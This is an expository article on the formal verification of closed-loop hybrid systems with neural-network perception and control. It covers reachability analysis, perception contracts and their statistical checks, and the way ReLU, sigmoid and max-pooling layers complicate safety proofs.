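# Verifying hybrid systems that contain ReLU, sigmoid and max-pooling components

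## The closed loop and the question asked of it

A hybrid system's state evolves continuously under differential equations and also changes by discrete jumps or switches of mode. In a car with cruise control, for example, speed and position vary smoothly while the software switches between holding a speed and braking. Many newer vehicles, aircraft and robots also contain neural networks, which process camera images or compute the steering and thrust. Verifying such a system means proving that a mathematical model of it can never enter a dangerous state from any starting state its designers allow. The networks make this proof difficult. Engineers build them from a few simple operations, including ReLU, sigmoid and max-pooling, but a network may apply these operations thousands or millions of times at every step, and its output then feeds back into the physical system.

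### The loop

The survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an aircraft that taxis by camera. The aircraft is the plant, the physical system under control, and its state includes its position on the taxiway. An onboard camera takes a picture, and a neural network uses it to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line. A network that estimates the plant's state from a sensor reading is called a perception network. A controller converts the estimated distance into a steering command, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes another picture. The safety requirement is that the true distance from the centre line, the cross-track error, never exceeds a limit d.

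Write x for the state of the plant and u for the control input. The plant moves according to

dx/dt = f(x, u).

The sensor produces a reading y = h(x, e), where e is everything in the surroundings that affects the image, such as lighting. The perception network p returns an estimate of the state, x̂ = p(y), and the controller κ returns u = κ(x̂). The controller may be a formula, a lookup table or a second neural network. Many studies leave out the camera and give the controller the true state, so x̂ = x and the controller is the only network in the loop.

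A digital controller reads the state at times 0, δ, 2δ and so on, and holds its output constant in between, which engineers call sample-and-hold. From kδ to (k+1)δ, the plant therefore obeys dx/dt = f(x, uₖ), where uₖ is computed from the reading at time kδ. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which presents a verification tool for such loops, also assumes that f is locally Lipschitz continuous, a mild smoothness condition that ensures a given state and input allow only one motion. If nothing disturbs the system, the starting state x₀ then determines its whole future, and the state at time t can be written as Φ(x₀, t), though there is usually no formula for Φ.

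Holding the controller's output constant between samples can change the verdict. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of an annual friendly competition between verification tools, and one of its problems is an inverted pendulum controlled by a network. The pendulum's angle must stay between 0 and 1 throughout the interval from 0.5 to 1 second. Three tools modelled the controller as sample-and-hold, with a period of 0.05 seconds, and all three proved the requirement. A fourth, immrax, supports only continuous feedback, and with continuous feedback a run from one corner of the starting set is still outside the required range at 0.5 seconds, which violates the requirement. Both verdicts can be right because the plant and the network were the same but the feedback loops differed.

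### Modes and guards

The same competition includes a cruise-control problem in which a network sets the acceleration of a car following another. The distance between them must stay above D_safe = 10 + 1.4·v, where v is the following car's speed. Suppose an engineer adds an emergency brake. The system then has two modes. In the mode "cruise" the acceleration comes from the network, and in the mode "brake" it is a fixed deceleration, so the function f differs between them. The system might leave "cruise" when the distance has fallen below D_safe plus some margin. A condition on the state under which the system may or must switch modes is called a guard. A switch can also change part of the state instantly, for instance by setting a timer to zero. If the guard permits the switch but does not force it, the system can evolve in several ways from the same state, and a proof has to cover all of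 them.

Modes can also determine which network runs. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues one of five advisories every second, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes the neural version as a set of 45 networks. The previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values) determine which one runs.

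### The layers

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. A typical neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum z through a fixed nonlinear function called an activation. A max-pooling unit has no weights and returns the largest of its inputs.

| Operation | Formula | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
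| ReLU (rectified linear unit) | max(z, 0) | Makes the network nonlinear at almost no computing cost |
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) | Squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 |
| Tanh | (e^z − e^(−z)) / (e^z + e^(−z)) | Squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, often to keep a command within physical limits |
| Max-pooling | max{x₁, …, xₙ} | Keeps the strongest signal in a small window of an image |

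ReLU consists of two straight pieces with a kink at zero, where it has no derivative. Sigmoid and tanh are smooth everywhere. None of the three ever decreases as its input grows. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out that this property makes ranges easy to find, because the smallest and largest outputs over an interval occur at its two ends. Max-pooling is common in image networks, and *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) describes it as crucial for detecting features. In *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out that max-pooling is difficult to verify because it depends on several inputs at once, whereas ReLU, sigmoid and tanh each depend on a single number.

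### Reachable sets and verdicts

The designers of a system rarely know its exact starting state, so a proof begins from a set of possible starting states, X₀. In the cruise-control problem, the front car starts between positions 90 and 110 and the following car between 10 and 11, with small ranges for their speeds. The front car then brakes, and the gap between the cars must stay above D_safe for five seconds. At the start, the gap is between 79 and 100 and D_safe is about 52. The question is whether the network, which acts every tenth of a second, can let the gap fall to D_safe from any of these starting states.

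The reachable set R(t) contains every state the system can be in at time t if it starts in X₀. The system is safe up to time T if R(t) contains no state from the set of bad states B for any t between 0 and T. Since Φ has no formula, verification tools generally cannot compute R(t) exactly. They instead compute an over-approximation, a set that contains all of R(t) and possibly other states. If this set contains no bad states, neither does R(t).

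Wang and colleagues set out the standard procedure, which handles one control step at a time:

1. Take a set Xₖ that contains every state possible at time kδ.
2. Compute a set Uₖ that contains every command the controller can issue from Xₖ.
3. Compute a set that contains every trajectory from Xₖ, under any constant command in Uₖ, during the whole of the step.
4. Take the part of that set that belongs to the end of the step as Xₖ₊₁, and repeat.

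The sets from the third line, joined end to end, form a flowpipe, a chain of over-approximations covering all trajectories over a time interval. The flowpipe also covers the times between samples, so the analysis cannot miss a collision halfway through a step. Over-approximation error can accumulate, however, because the next step treats every state in Xₖ as reachable, including states that no trajectory reaches. The sets can then grow until they intersect B even though no trajectory enters it. Much of the later work on these systems, including the Taylor models that Wang and colleagues use, is aimed at slowing this growth.

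A method is sound if it never declares an unsafe model safe. Sound tools return one of three verdicts. "Verified" means the requirement holds for all starting states, "falsified" means a counterexample refutes it, and "unknown" means the over-approximation touches B but the tool found no counterexample. An "unknown" implies little about the system itself. For one of the two controllers in the competition's double pendulum benchmark, the tool CORA returned "unknown" after about six seconds. CROWN-Reach proved the same requirement in 67 seconds by cutting the starting set into 225 pieces and analysing each.

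A simulator solves the differential equations only approximately, so an apparent violation found during falsification could be a numerical artefact. CORA's developers therefore look for a violating run by random simulation, then recompute that run with reachability analysis before they report the requirement as false.

### Why simulation cannot replace the proof

Simulation checks one starting state at a time, and X₀ has infinitely many. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) therefore classify the search for counterexamples as falsification, which is good at finding faults but gives a weaker guarantee than verification. The ACAS Xu case suggests that this difference matters in practice even with many samples.

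Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an aircraft that obeys each advisory at once. They divided the bad states, in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation, into small cells. They then computed backwards from each cell to see whether any legitimate starting state leads there. To make this feasible, they rounded the state before it entered the networks. They then replayed each suspicious case on the original, unrounded system, and real collisions appeared, usually within a minute.

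Bak and Tran then ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations under the same ideal assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17.07 collisions on average. With the aircraft approaching each other vertically, the average was 0.07, or seven collisions in 150 million runs, so at least 93 of the 100 batches had none. The fastest own aircraft in those seven collisions was flying at 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second. Simulation is the right tool for estimating how often accidents happen under realistic traffic, which is what the system's developers had used it for, but it is a poor guide to whether they can happen. Bak and Tran could also prove the rounded system safe when the own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. No number of simulations could establish this, because it covers infinitely many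 encounters. The proof does not carry over to the unrounded networks, and it checks for collisions only once a second.

### Checking the network and checking the loop

Much of the research on neural network verification is open-loop, meaning that it considers a network on its own. In the notation of *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), the usual question is whether a network f_NN maps every input in a set X to an output outside a set P of unsafe outputs. A typical open-loop requirement for ACAS Xu is that the system commands a turn whenever the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Closed-loop verification considers the trajectory of the whole system, in which the network's output acts on the plant and the plant's new state returns to the network.

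An open-loop property does not imply a closed-loop one. It covers a single execution of the network, so it does not establish whether the turn is sharp enough at the current speed, or whether a different advisory a few seconds later undoes it. In one of Bak and Tran's collisions, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks commanded a turn that took it back. A closed-loop property does not imply an open-loop one either, since a network may break an input-output rule only in states that the loop never reaches.

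Tools built for networks cannot be applied directly to the loop, either. Ivanov (2018) notes in *Verisig* that such tools work with piecewise-linear constraints, which do not capture a nonlinear plant's dynamics. The two problems also differ in principle, as Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) make precise in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*. For a ReLU network alone, with input and output sets described by linear inequalities, the reachability problem is NP-complete, and the known algorithms always finish but can take exponential time. When there is no limit on how long the loop runs, the problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case.

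The proof uses almost no physics, since the plant only copies the command into the state. The network has six hidden layers, three inputs and three outputs. Both the inputs and the outputs represent the current line of a small computer program and the values of two counters. Each pass through the network carries out one instruction, and the loop repeats this. The system reaches the bad set exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can decide for all programs whether they halt.

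### With and without a time limit

Bounded-time safety means that no bad state is reachable before some time T. A flowpipe establishes this kind of safety, and the competition's horizons run from 0.4 seconds for one of the double-pendulum controllers to 40 seconds for a spacecraft docking. A five-second proof for cruise control does not rule out a bad state in the sixth second. Unbounded-time safety means that no bad state is ever reachable, and Schilling and Zimmermann's result applies to it in full. They show that for some simple classes of plant, a computer can check one step, then two, and so on, and will eventually find a bad state if one is reachable. If the system is safe, that search never ends. Proving safety for all time therefore needs a different kind of argument, usually a set of safe states that the system cannot leave once it is inside.

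### Two ways to treat the perception network

One way to handle the perception network when proving such a loop safe is to replace it with a perception contract, which maps each true state to the set of estimates the network may return there without endangering the safety requirement. The proof then allows any estimate in that set and no longer involves the image or the network. Mitra and colleagues observe that decades of work on control and hybrid systems already address the kind of system that results. A separate proof must show that the real network, given real images, keeps to the contract.

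The other option is to leave the network in the loop and bound its layers at every control step. The proof then applies to the actual weights, but it requires a mathematical model of the camera and a network small enough to analyse. The controllers in the 2026 competition had at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and they received the state directly. Perception networks can have millions or billions of parameters. A proof can also combine the two options by using a contract for the camera network and analysing a neural controller layer by layer. The controller's ReLU and sigmoid layers then still need bounds, but the camera network's max-pooling layers no longer enter the reachability computation.

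## Stating what the perception network must guarantee

There is no direct way to specify what a perception network should do, because nobody can define, pixel by pixel, which images show an aircraft two metres left of the centre line. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) instead compares the network's estimate with the true state and works out how large an error the rest of the system can tolerate. The perception contract records this tolerance for each state.

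### The two conditions

Write o(x, e) for the estimate the network returns when the plant is in state x and the surroundings are e. This function combines the camera and the network, so o(x, e) = p(h(x, e)). Let S be the set of safe states, meaning all states outside the bad set B. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define a perception contract for a set of starting states X₀, a larger set of states X̃ and a set of environments E. It is a map M that assigns a set of estimates M(x) to each state x and meets two conditions:

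- (a) Conformance: o(x, e) lies in M(x) for every x in X̃ and every e in E.
- (b) Correctness: if the controller receives any estimate from M(x), possibly a different one at each step, every run from X₀ stays in S.

Enlarging M(x) makes (a) easier to satisfy but (b) harder. If M(x) contains every possible estimate, (a) holds trivially but (b) almost certainly fails. Condition (b) is easiest to satisfy when M(x) contains only the true value, but then no real network satisfies (a).

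When (a) and (b) both hold, the real system is safe. A real run starts in X₀, and by (a) M allows the network's first estimate. The system could therefore also reach the next state with M in place of the network. The same argument applies at every later step, and by (b) all of these states lie in S.

### A worked example

Take a vehicle whose only state variable is x, its offset from the centre line, and let y be the network's estimate of x (so y here is the estimate and not the camera image). At each step the controller corrects half of the estimated offset, which gives the next offset

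x⁺ = x − 0.5y.

The requirement is |x| ≤ 1, and the vehicle may start anywhere in that range. With perfect perception, y = x and the offset halves at each step.

The next state is safe exactly when −1 ≤ x − 0.5y ≤ 1. Solving for y gives 2x − 2 ≤ y ≤ 2x + 2, so the loosest contract is

M(x) = [2x − 2, 2x + 2].

The vehicle stays in bounds after one step exactly when the estimate lies in this interval, and the same argument then applies to the next step. At x = 0 the estimate can be wrong by 2 in either direction. At x = 1 it can be 3 too high but only 1 too low, because a negative estimate would steer the vehicle further out. A single error bound for all states could therefore be no larger than 1. The contract covers only safety, so a network that always returned 0 would satisfy it, even though the vehicle would stay at its starting offset.

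Both bounds are straight lines, so proving (b) takes only school algebra. Proving (a) involves the network's kinks and curves. Leaving out the camera, suppose the network computes y = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(−x). This equals 2x for positive x and x for negative x, and a proof has to check the two cases separately. For positive x, 2x always lies between 2x − 2 and 2x + 2. For negative x, x lies between them as long as x ≥ −2. In general, n ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ such cases, sigmoid layers replace the straight pieces with curves, and max-pooling adds a case for each input that could be the largest. With a real camera, proving (a) also requires a camera model.

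### The apparent circularity

Li and colleagues require X̃ to contain every state the real system can reach. They say X̃ can be a very crude over-approximation, so it can be computed without relying on the contract to bound the network's estimates. Suppose the vehicle's software clips every estimate to the range from −4 to 4. One step then moves the vehicle by at most 2, so after ten steps |x| is at most 21, whatever the network does. That bound is too loose to prove |x| ≤ 1, but it gives a range over which to check conformance. If the network conforms throughout that range, the contract proves |x| ≤ 1 for those ten steps.

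It is enough to check conformance on S, which in the example means |x| ≤ 1. The step-by-step argument for safety uses (a) only at states that the system can reach with M in place of the network, and by (b), all of those states are in S. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) defines contracts in this way, with both conditions on a single set of safe states that the system must not leave.

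### Contracts made of pieces

For most plants, the loosest contract has no formula as simple as the one in the example. Astorga and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to express in any reasonably simple logic. Researchers therefore look for a simpler, stricter contract, often one made of several pieces. In the example, one could divide the range of x at −0.5 and 0.5 and set a fixed limit on the error |y − x| in each part. The middle part can tolerate an error of up to 1.5, and the outer parts only 1. Using more parts would bring the contract closer to the loosest one.

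The error allowed by such a contract changes abruptly at the boundaries, so (b) has to be checked case by case. If a set of possible states straddles x = 0.5, the analysis must either split the set there or allow the larger error on both sides. A contract can also be a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the true state and the estimate. A solver then has to consider every path through the tree, and the allowed estimates may form an irregular or disconnected set. Condition (a) also becomes harder to prove, because the proof has to check the network against different inequalities in each piece.

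### Lane keeping

In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022) built a contract of this kind for a simulated electric car. Its perception network, LaneNet, detects lane markings in colour images of 512 × 256 pixels, and further software uses them to estimate the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading relative to the lane. The lane is 4 metres wide, and the contract covers distances up to 1.2 metres and headings up to 15 degrees. This range is divided into 40, 80 or 160 rectangles.

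Within each rectangle, the allowed set is a disc. Linear regression on simulated images determines its centre, which is the network's typical estimate for a given true state, including any systematic bias. The radius comes from the safety requirement, an invariant that must remain true from one step to the next. Here, the invariant is that the tracking error, which combines distance and heading, never grows. A solver finds the estimate closest to the centre that would make the controller break this invariant, and the radius is slightly less than the distance from the centre to that estimate. This makes (b) hold, which Hsieh and colleagues confirmed by running the program checker CBMC on C code for the controller and the car's motion.

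They only tested (a). For each rectangle they collected at least 300 images, with two, four or six lanes and in daylight or at dawn, and counted how many estimates fell inside the disc. With the finest grid the share exceeded 90% in several rectangles, but it was very low in two areas. In one, the car is far from the centre and pointing further away, and the network's errors are dangerous. The other is the middle of the lane, where the tracking error is almost zero and even a tiny estimation error makes it grow, although the car is in no danger. When Hsieh and colleagues required only that the tracking error stay below 1.27, the problem in the middle disappeared but the one in the first area remained. Low conformance can therefore result from an overly strict invariant as well as from the network.

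Astorga and colleagues used the same car and network but wrote the contract as a decision tree. They collected 24,144 simulated images with known true states and divided the states into 40 regions. A learning program proposes a tree that accepts all the safe estimates in a region. A solver then searches for an estimate that the tree accepts but would break the invariant. If it finds one, the learning program adds it to the estimates to reject and proposes a new tree.

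One resulting tree covers a car 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the centre and turned slightly towards it. If the errors in distance and heading add up to less than 0.163, the heading error must be below 0.132. If they add up to more, the sum must stay below 0.415 and a further inequality must hold. An engineer would probably not write this rule by hand, and Astorga and colleagues cite it as a reason for automating the search.

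The procedure found a contract in all 40 regions when the invariant tolerated small errors near the lane centre and speeds ranged from 2.5 to 3 metres per second, though one region took 141 rounds. The extra flexibility of trees matters most where the network is unreliable. In a comparison at constant speed, the earlier method's discs covered on average only 51% of the safe training estimates in regions that also contained unsafe ones, while the trees covered 100%. Computing the trees took over a minute and a half per region, compared with about five seconds for the discs.

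In the 30 regions where every training estimate was safe, condition (a) holds for all the training images and is unproved for others. In the remaining 10 regions the condition is false, because the training images include estimates that would break the invariant and the contract leaves these out. The system is therefore unsafe in some states, and the contract helps find them. Condition (b) has a smaller gap, because the solver approximates trigonometric functions and sometimes returned counterexamples that the tree already excluded. When it returned only these, Astorga and colleagues accepted the contract, although they acknowledge that this is not a proof.

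They also tested the contracts as monitors on 800 simulated drives. The contracts correctly classified 99.89% of estimates as safe or unsafe in regions with only safe training images, and 88.57% in the other regions. Such a monitor can catch errors that are harmless at the time. In one case, LaneNet detected two lanes on a three-lane road. The error left the car within its invariant at low speed but would have broken the invariant at a higher speed. The contract rejected the estimate because an estimate must be safe at every speed in the model. The monitor needs the true state, so it works only in simulation or on a test track with extra sensors.

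### Landing an aircraft and flying through gates

The lane-keeping studies fixed the range of lighting and roads in advance. Li and colleagues (2023) let an algorithm choose the environments along with the contract. Given a nominal environment in which the system works, it proceeds as follows:

1. Sample states and environments, and run the perception software on each. Fit a centre to the estimates by regression, then fit a radius that depends on the state, so that a chosen share of the estimates falls within it.
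2. Compute an over-approximation of the reachable set, allowing every estimate in the contract.
3. If this set always stays within the safe region, return the contract and its environments.
4. If at some time it lies entirely outside the safe region, report a counterexample.
5. If it lies partly outside, divide the starting states, discard some environments in which the estimates are poor, and return to the first step.

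The first test involved an aircraft with a six-dimensional state approaching a runway from 2.3 kilometres away. A neural network finds known points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric algorithm computes the aircraft's position and orientation from them. The environment consists of the ambient light level and the sun's angle. For one set of starting states, the contract-finding algorithm found a contract after 12 rounds of refinement. It discarded most conditions with very dim or very bright ambient light, as well as some with nearly normal light in which a low sun caused glare on the runway. It kept some dim conditions in which the low sun provided enough extra light. For a larger starting set, it returned a counterexample, and all 30 simulations from the states and environments it had identified violated the requirement.

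The target for conformance was 90%, and the final contract contained 92.4% of about 40,000 sampled estimates. Li and colleagues then simulated 30 landings in the accepted environments. All 30 were safe, but one left the computed reachable set. No landing could leave a true over-approximation, so this one is direct evidence that (a) fails. The proof of (b) still holds, but only for a system whose network's estimates always fall within the contract.

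Their other system is a small drone with a twelve-dimensional state that flies through a series of gates. It estimates its position with a particle filter, which combines the current image with earlier ones. Perception was so sensitive to fog and light that Li and colleagues lowered the conformance target to 70%. After 23 refinements, their contract contained 72.4% of the sampled estimates. All 20 simulated flights in the accepted environments were safe, while 19 of 20 in the rejected environments were not. The method seems good at separating favourable conditions from dangerous ones. But because more than a quarter of the sampled estimates fell outside the contract, the reachable set is closer to a well-informed prediction of the drone's behaviour than to a proof.

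### Lyapunov perception contracts

Landing also requires the aircraft to return to the approach path after a disturbance, which is more than staying within bounds. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, build this into (b) with a Lyapunov function V, which gives each state a number that is larger the further the state is from a target set. The contract must satisfy

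∇V(x) · f(x, y) ≤ −W(x) for every estimate y in M(x),

where f describes the plant together with its controller, and W is positive outside the target set and zero inside it. The left side is the rate at which V changes. The condition therefore forces V to fall until the aircraft is in the target set, whichever allowed estimates the controller receives.

For the landing aircraft, V is half the squared position error plus a term for the orientation error. The target set contains all states with V ≤ 6.48, so the position error there is at most 3.6 metres. To check the condition, the algorithm divides the states outside the target set into small cells and bounds the rate of change of V in each using CROWN, a tool for computing linear bounds on neural networks. Here CROWN bounds the behaviour of the plant under the contract, and the calculation does not involve the camera network. If the check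 fails, the algorithm removes some environments and fits a new contract. Li and colleagues found contracts both for simulated images and for Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varied light and snow.

Conformance is again checked only on samples, which matters more here than before because convergence is a claim about unlimited time. A network that breaks the contract on even a small share of images will keep breaking it, and V can rise each time.

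### What the percentages refer to

A measured conformance of 92.4% is a sample average. To relate it to the true share q, Hsieh and colleagues and both landing studies use Hoeffding's inequality. If a share q̂ of n independently drawn images conforms, then with probability at least 1 − δ

q ≥ q̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With 300 images and δ = 0.1, the true share is at most 0.062 below the measured one. The inequality assumes the contract was fixed before the images were sampled. Hsieh and colleagues satisfied this assumption by using separate test images. The landing algorithms fit the contract to the same images they use to measure the share, so their stated guarantee does not strictly follow. With 40,000 images and a simple contract, though, the error is probably small.

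Conformal prediction, a statistical method for putting error bounds around predictions, avoids the problem by keeping the two sets of images apart. It uses one set to fit a centre c(x) and a scale s(x), which is larger in states where the network tends to make larger errors. The other set contains n fresh images, each of which gives a scaled error |o(x, e) − c(x)| / s(x). Let r be the k-th smallest of these errors, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With 999 images and α = 0.1, r is the 900th smallest. The contract allows every estimate within r·s(x) of c(x), so its width depends on the state. If a new image comes from the same source as the n fresh ones, its estimate satisfies the contract with probability at least 1 − α.

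This probability is for one new image, averaged over the random choice of both the n fresh images and the new one. It may not hold in every state. If 5% of the images come from the edge of the lane, a 90% contract could fail on all of them. Calibrating each region separately gives a probability for each region, but one that is still averaged over the states within it.

The percentage of estimates that satisfy the contract is also not the probability that a whole run is safe. Each 20-second drive in the tests by Astorga and colleagues produced at least 400 estimates. If each estimate independently had a 99% chance of satisfying the contract, all 400 would do so in only about 2% of drives. Real errors are not independent, and a breach need not cause an accident. In the 30 simulated landings, 1.4% of the estimates broke the contract, but every landing was safe. Hsieh and colleagues warn against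 reading their percentages as probabilities of safety.

To obtain a probability for a whole run, one can calibrate on complete runs and score each by its largest scaled error. If the loop is safe under the resulting contract, a new run from the same source is safe with probability at least 1 − α. For α = 0.001 this takes at least 999 runs, and observing 999 safe runs would support much the same conclusion, so the contract's main advantage is that it identifies the states with little margin for error. Neither guarantee holds if a change in the weather, the camera or the controller alters the distribution of runs.

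Probabilistic abstractions replace the set M(x) with a random model of the errors. They divide the states into a finite number of cells and assign each cell a probability for every possible estimate, usually by counting the network's errors on labelled images. The closed loop is then a random process, and a computer can calculate its chance of reaching a bad state. Li and colleagues describe work by Păsăreanu, Mangal, Gopinath and others that uses probabilistic models with discrete states to analyse TaxiNet, a network for steering an aircraft along a taxiway. That work derives the weakest assumption about perception under which the system still meets its requirement. The derivation doesn't use the network, much as the interval [2x − 2, 2x + 2] came from the equation of motion alone. Models of this kind often treat errors at successive steps as independent once the state is known. The calculated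 risk can therefore be much too low when errors persist, for example when glare from a low sun misleads the network for many steps in a row.

### From the estimate back to the state

A contract starts from the true state, but a vehicle on the road has only the estimate. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2024), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, therefore use an inverse perception contract, which maps each estimate to a set that contains the true value with high probability. The purpose, according to an earlier version, *Learning-based Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023), is to find how large the perception error can be, so that designers can build a controller that tolerates it.

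Miao and colleagues use the same idea to correct perception while the vehicle is driving. The preimage of an estimate y under a contract M is the set of states x for which M(x) contains y. In the worked example, y = 1 has the preimage −0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1.5, which is too wide to be very useful. If the network were known to be accurate to within 0.2, the preimage would be 0.8 ≤ x ≤ 1.2. Correcting estimates therefore requires a tight contract, even though conformance to a loose one is easier to prove.

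Miao and colleagues' correction picks the most dangerous state in the preimage, as measured by a risk function, and the controller acts as if that were the true state. They tested it on simulated cars that keep to a lane and follow another vehicle, combining three roads, six weather conditions and three controllers into 54 scenarios. With perfect perception all 54 were safe, but with neural networks doing the perception, the car crashed or left its lane in 45. The correction made 33 of those safe and increased the average time to finish by only 2.8%.

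The method's theorem guarantees safety if the network conforms fully to the contract. Miao and colleagues learned the preimages from about 5,000 examples, and on test data the learned set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. In all 12 scenarios that remained unsafe after the correction, the true state had at some point been outside the set. The theorem also assumes that any command that is safe in a riskier state is safe in a less risky one. That is plausible for the distance to the car ahead, since braking is safe at any distance. It is doubtful for the position in the lane if risk depends only on the distance from the centre. Steering right is safe for a car at the left edge, but it could take a car near the right edge out of its lane, even if that car is slightly closer to the centre and so counts as less at risk.

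## What ReLU, sigmoid and max-pooling do to the analysis

A proof that checks a perception contract or bounds a neural controller must cover every output the network can return over a set of inputs. ReLU and max-pooling have kinks, where they are not differentiable, and they divide the network's function into a very large number of linear pieces. Sigmoid is smooth, but polynomial equations and inequalities cannot describe it exactly. A method that handles the kinks may not handle the number of pieces, and solving either problem does not help with sigmoid.

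### Kinks

In the worked example, the vehicle's network computes y = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(−x) from the offset x. The slope of y is 1 for negative x and 2 for positive x, so y has no derivative at x = 0. Max-pooling also has no derivative where two inputs tie for the largest.

A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by a polynomial built from its derivatives there. Suppose a tool expands y around x = −0.1 to bound it for x between −0.5 and 0.3. The expansion is the line y = x, which gives estimates from −0.5 to 0.3, but the network returns 0.6 at x = 0.3. The standard error term does not reveal the mistake because it depends on the second derivative, which is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist.

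Mean-value bounds fail for a related reason. They rely on the fact that the average slope of a differentiable function between two points equals its derivative somewhere in between. From x = −1 to x = 1, y rises from −1 to 2, an average slope of 1.5, but its derivative only takes the values 1 and 2. Allowing every slope from 1 to 2 gives a valid bound for any two points. Barrier conditions prove safety from the gradient of a function of the state, which may not exist everywhere if that function contains ReLUs or maxima.

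A kink is a mild defect because the output never jumps. A function g is Lipschitz continuous if some constant L satisfies |g(a) − g(b)| ≤ L·|a − b| for all a and b. The smallest such L is 1 for ReLU and tanh, and 1/4 for sigmoid, which is steepest at zero. It is also 1 for max-pooling, whose output can't change by more than the largest change in any input. A network made of such layers is Lipschitz too. Multiplying the layers' constants, which must account for their weights, gives a valid but often very loose constant for the whole network.

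ReLU, sigmoid and max-pooling have bounded slopes, so with a locally Lipschitz plant, the motion from each starting state is unique even under continuous feedback, at least until the state grows without limit. An infinitely steep slope could break this uniqueness. For example, the equation dx/dt = √|x| has many solutions from x = 0, because the state can stay there for any length of time before it moves off.

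Sample-and-hold changes where the kinks appear. Suppose the vehicle's offset changes at the constant rate −0.5y for a period of one second, where y is the estimate from the start of the period. After t seconds the offset is

x(t) = x₀ − 0.5·t·y(x₀),

which equals (1 − t)·x₀ for positive x₀ and (1 − t/2)·x₀ for negative x₀. For any one starting state this is a straight line in time, so a solver can expand the motion in time as usual. The kink lies in how x(t) depends on x₀. Halfway through the period, the slope is 0.5 for positive x₀ and 0.75 for negative x₀. A tool that writes the final state as a polynomial in the starting state has to deal with this, and each further period applies the network again and can add more kinks. With continuous feedback, kinks can appear in time as well, because the acceleration may change abruptly when a trajectory crosses one.

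### The number of linear pieces

Fixing the sign of every ReLU's input in a network makes the network a single linear function. Only unstable neurons, the ReLUs whose input range includes zero, need this choice, so the n in the earlier count of 2ⁿ cases counts only them. In max-pooling with 2 × 2 windows, any of the four values in a window can be the maximum. A 24 × 24 grid has 144 such windows and therefore up to 4¹⁴⁴ selections, about 5 × 10⁸⁶.

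Most of these combinations are impossible because the choices all depend on the same inputs. For example, ReLU(x − 1) cannot be active while ReLU(x) is inactive. With two inputs, each ReLU in the first layer switches along a straight line in the plane, and n lines cut the plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions. A hundred ReLUs therefore produce at most 5,051 linear pieces, far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ combinations. Within each region the next layer's inputs are again linear, so that layer cuts the region in the same way. For five layers of 200 ReLUs, the bound is 20,101⁵, or about 3 × 10²¹ pieces, which is far below the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations but still too many to list.

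Max-pooling behaves similarly. Suppose a camera films a fixed scene in which only the brightness of two lamps varies. Light adds up, so each pixel is a linear function of the two brightnesses. The first convolution layer computes weighted sums of neighbouring pixels, so the values it passes to the pooling layer are also linear. The position of the largest value in a four-value pooling window can change only where two of the values are equal. Each window has six pairs of values, and each pair is equal along a line in the plane of lamp brightnesses. The 144 windows therefore give 864 lines, which divide the plane into at most 373,681 regions, compared with 4¹⁴⁴ ways to pick one value from every window.

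### Why the search stays hard

These counts help only when a network has few inputs and few layers. If n ReLUs each depend on a different input, all 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs can occur. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) shows that reachability for a single network is NP-complete with every piecewise-linear activation, including ReLU.

The hardness half of the proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. In the puzzle, known as 3SAT, one must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause, such as "A or B or C", holds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, this clause becomes

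1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c),

which is 0 if all three variables are 0, and 1 otherwise. A second gadget, ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) − ½, is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, so requiring it to be zero excludes the values in between. The network adds up its clauses, and the sum can reach the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast algorithm for networks would therefore also solve every 3SAT puzzle quickly, and nobody knows how to do that. Sälzer and Lange show that one hidden layer is enough for this hardness. So are weights and constants limited to three values, one negative, one zero and one positive.

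The other half of the proof shows that an unsafe network has a short certificate, which lists the linear piece that each neuron uses. Fixing these pieces leaves a system of linear inequalities, which linear programming can solve quickly to find a matching input. Katz and colleagues claimed NP-completeness in 2017, but Sälzer and Lange found gaps in both halves of their argument. The earlier proof used the input as the certificate without showing that it can be written in a reasonable number of digits. Its gadget for pushing inputs towards 0 or 1 also allowed every value in between. The repaired proof first appeared in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021).

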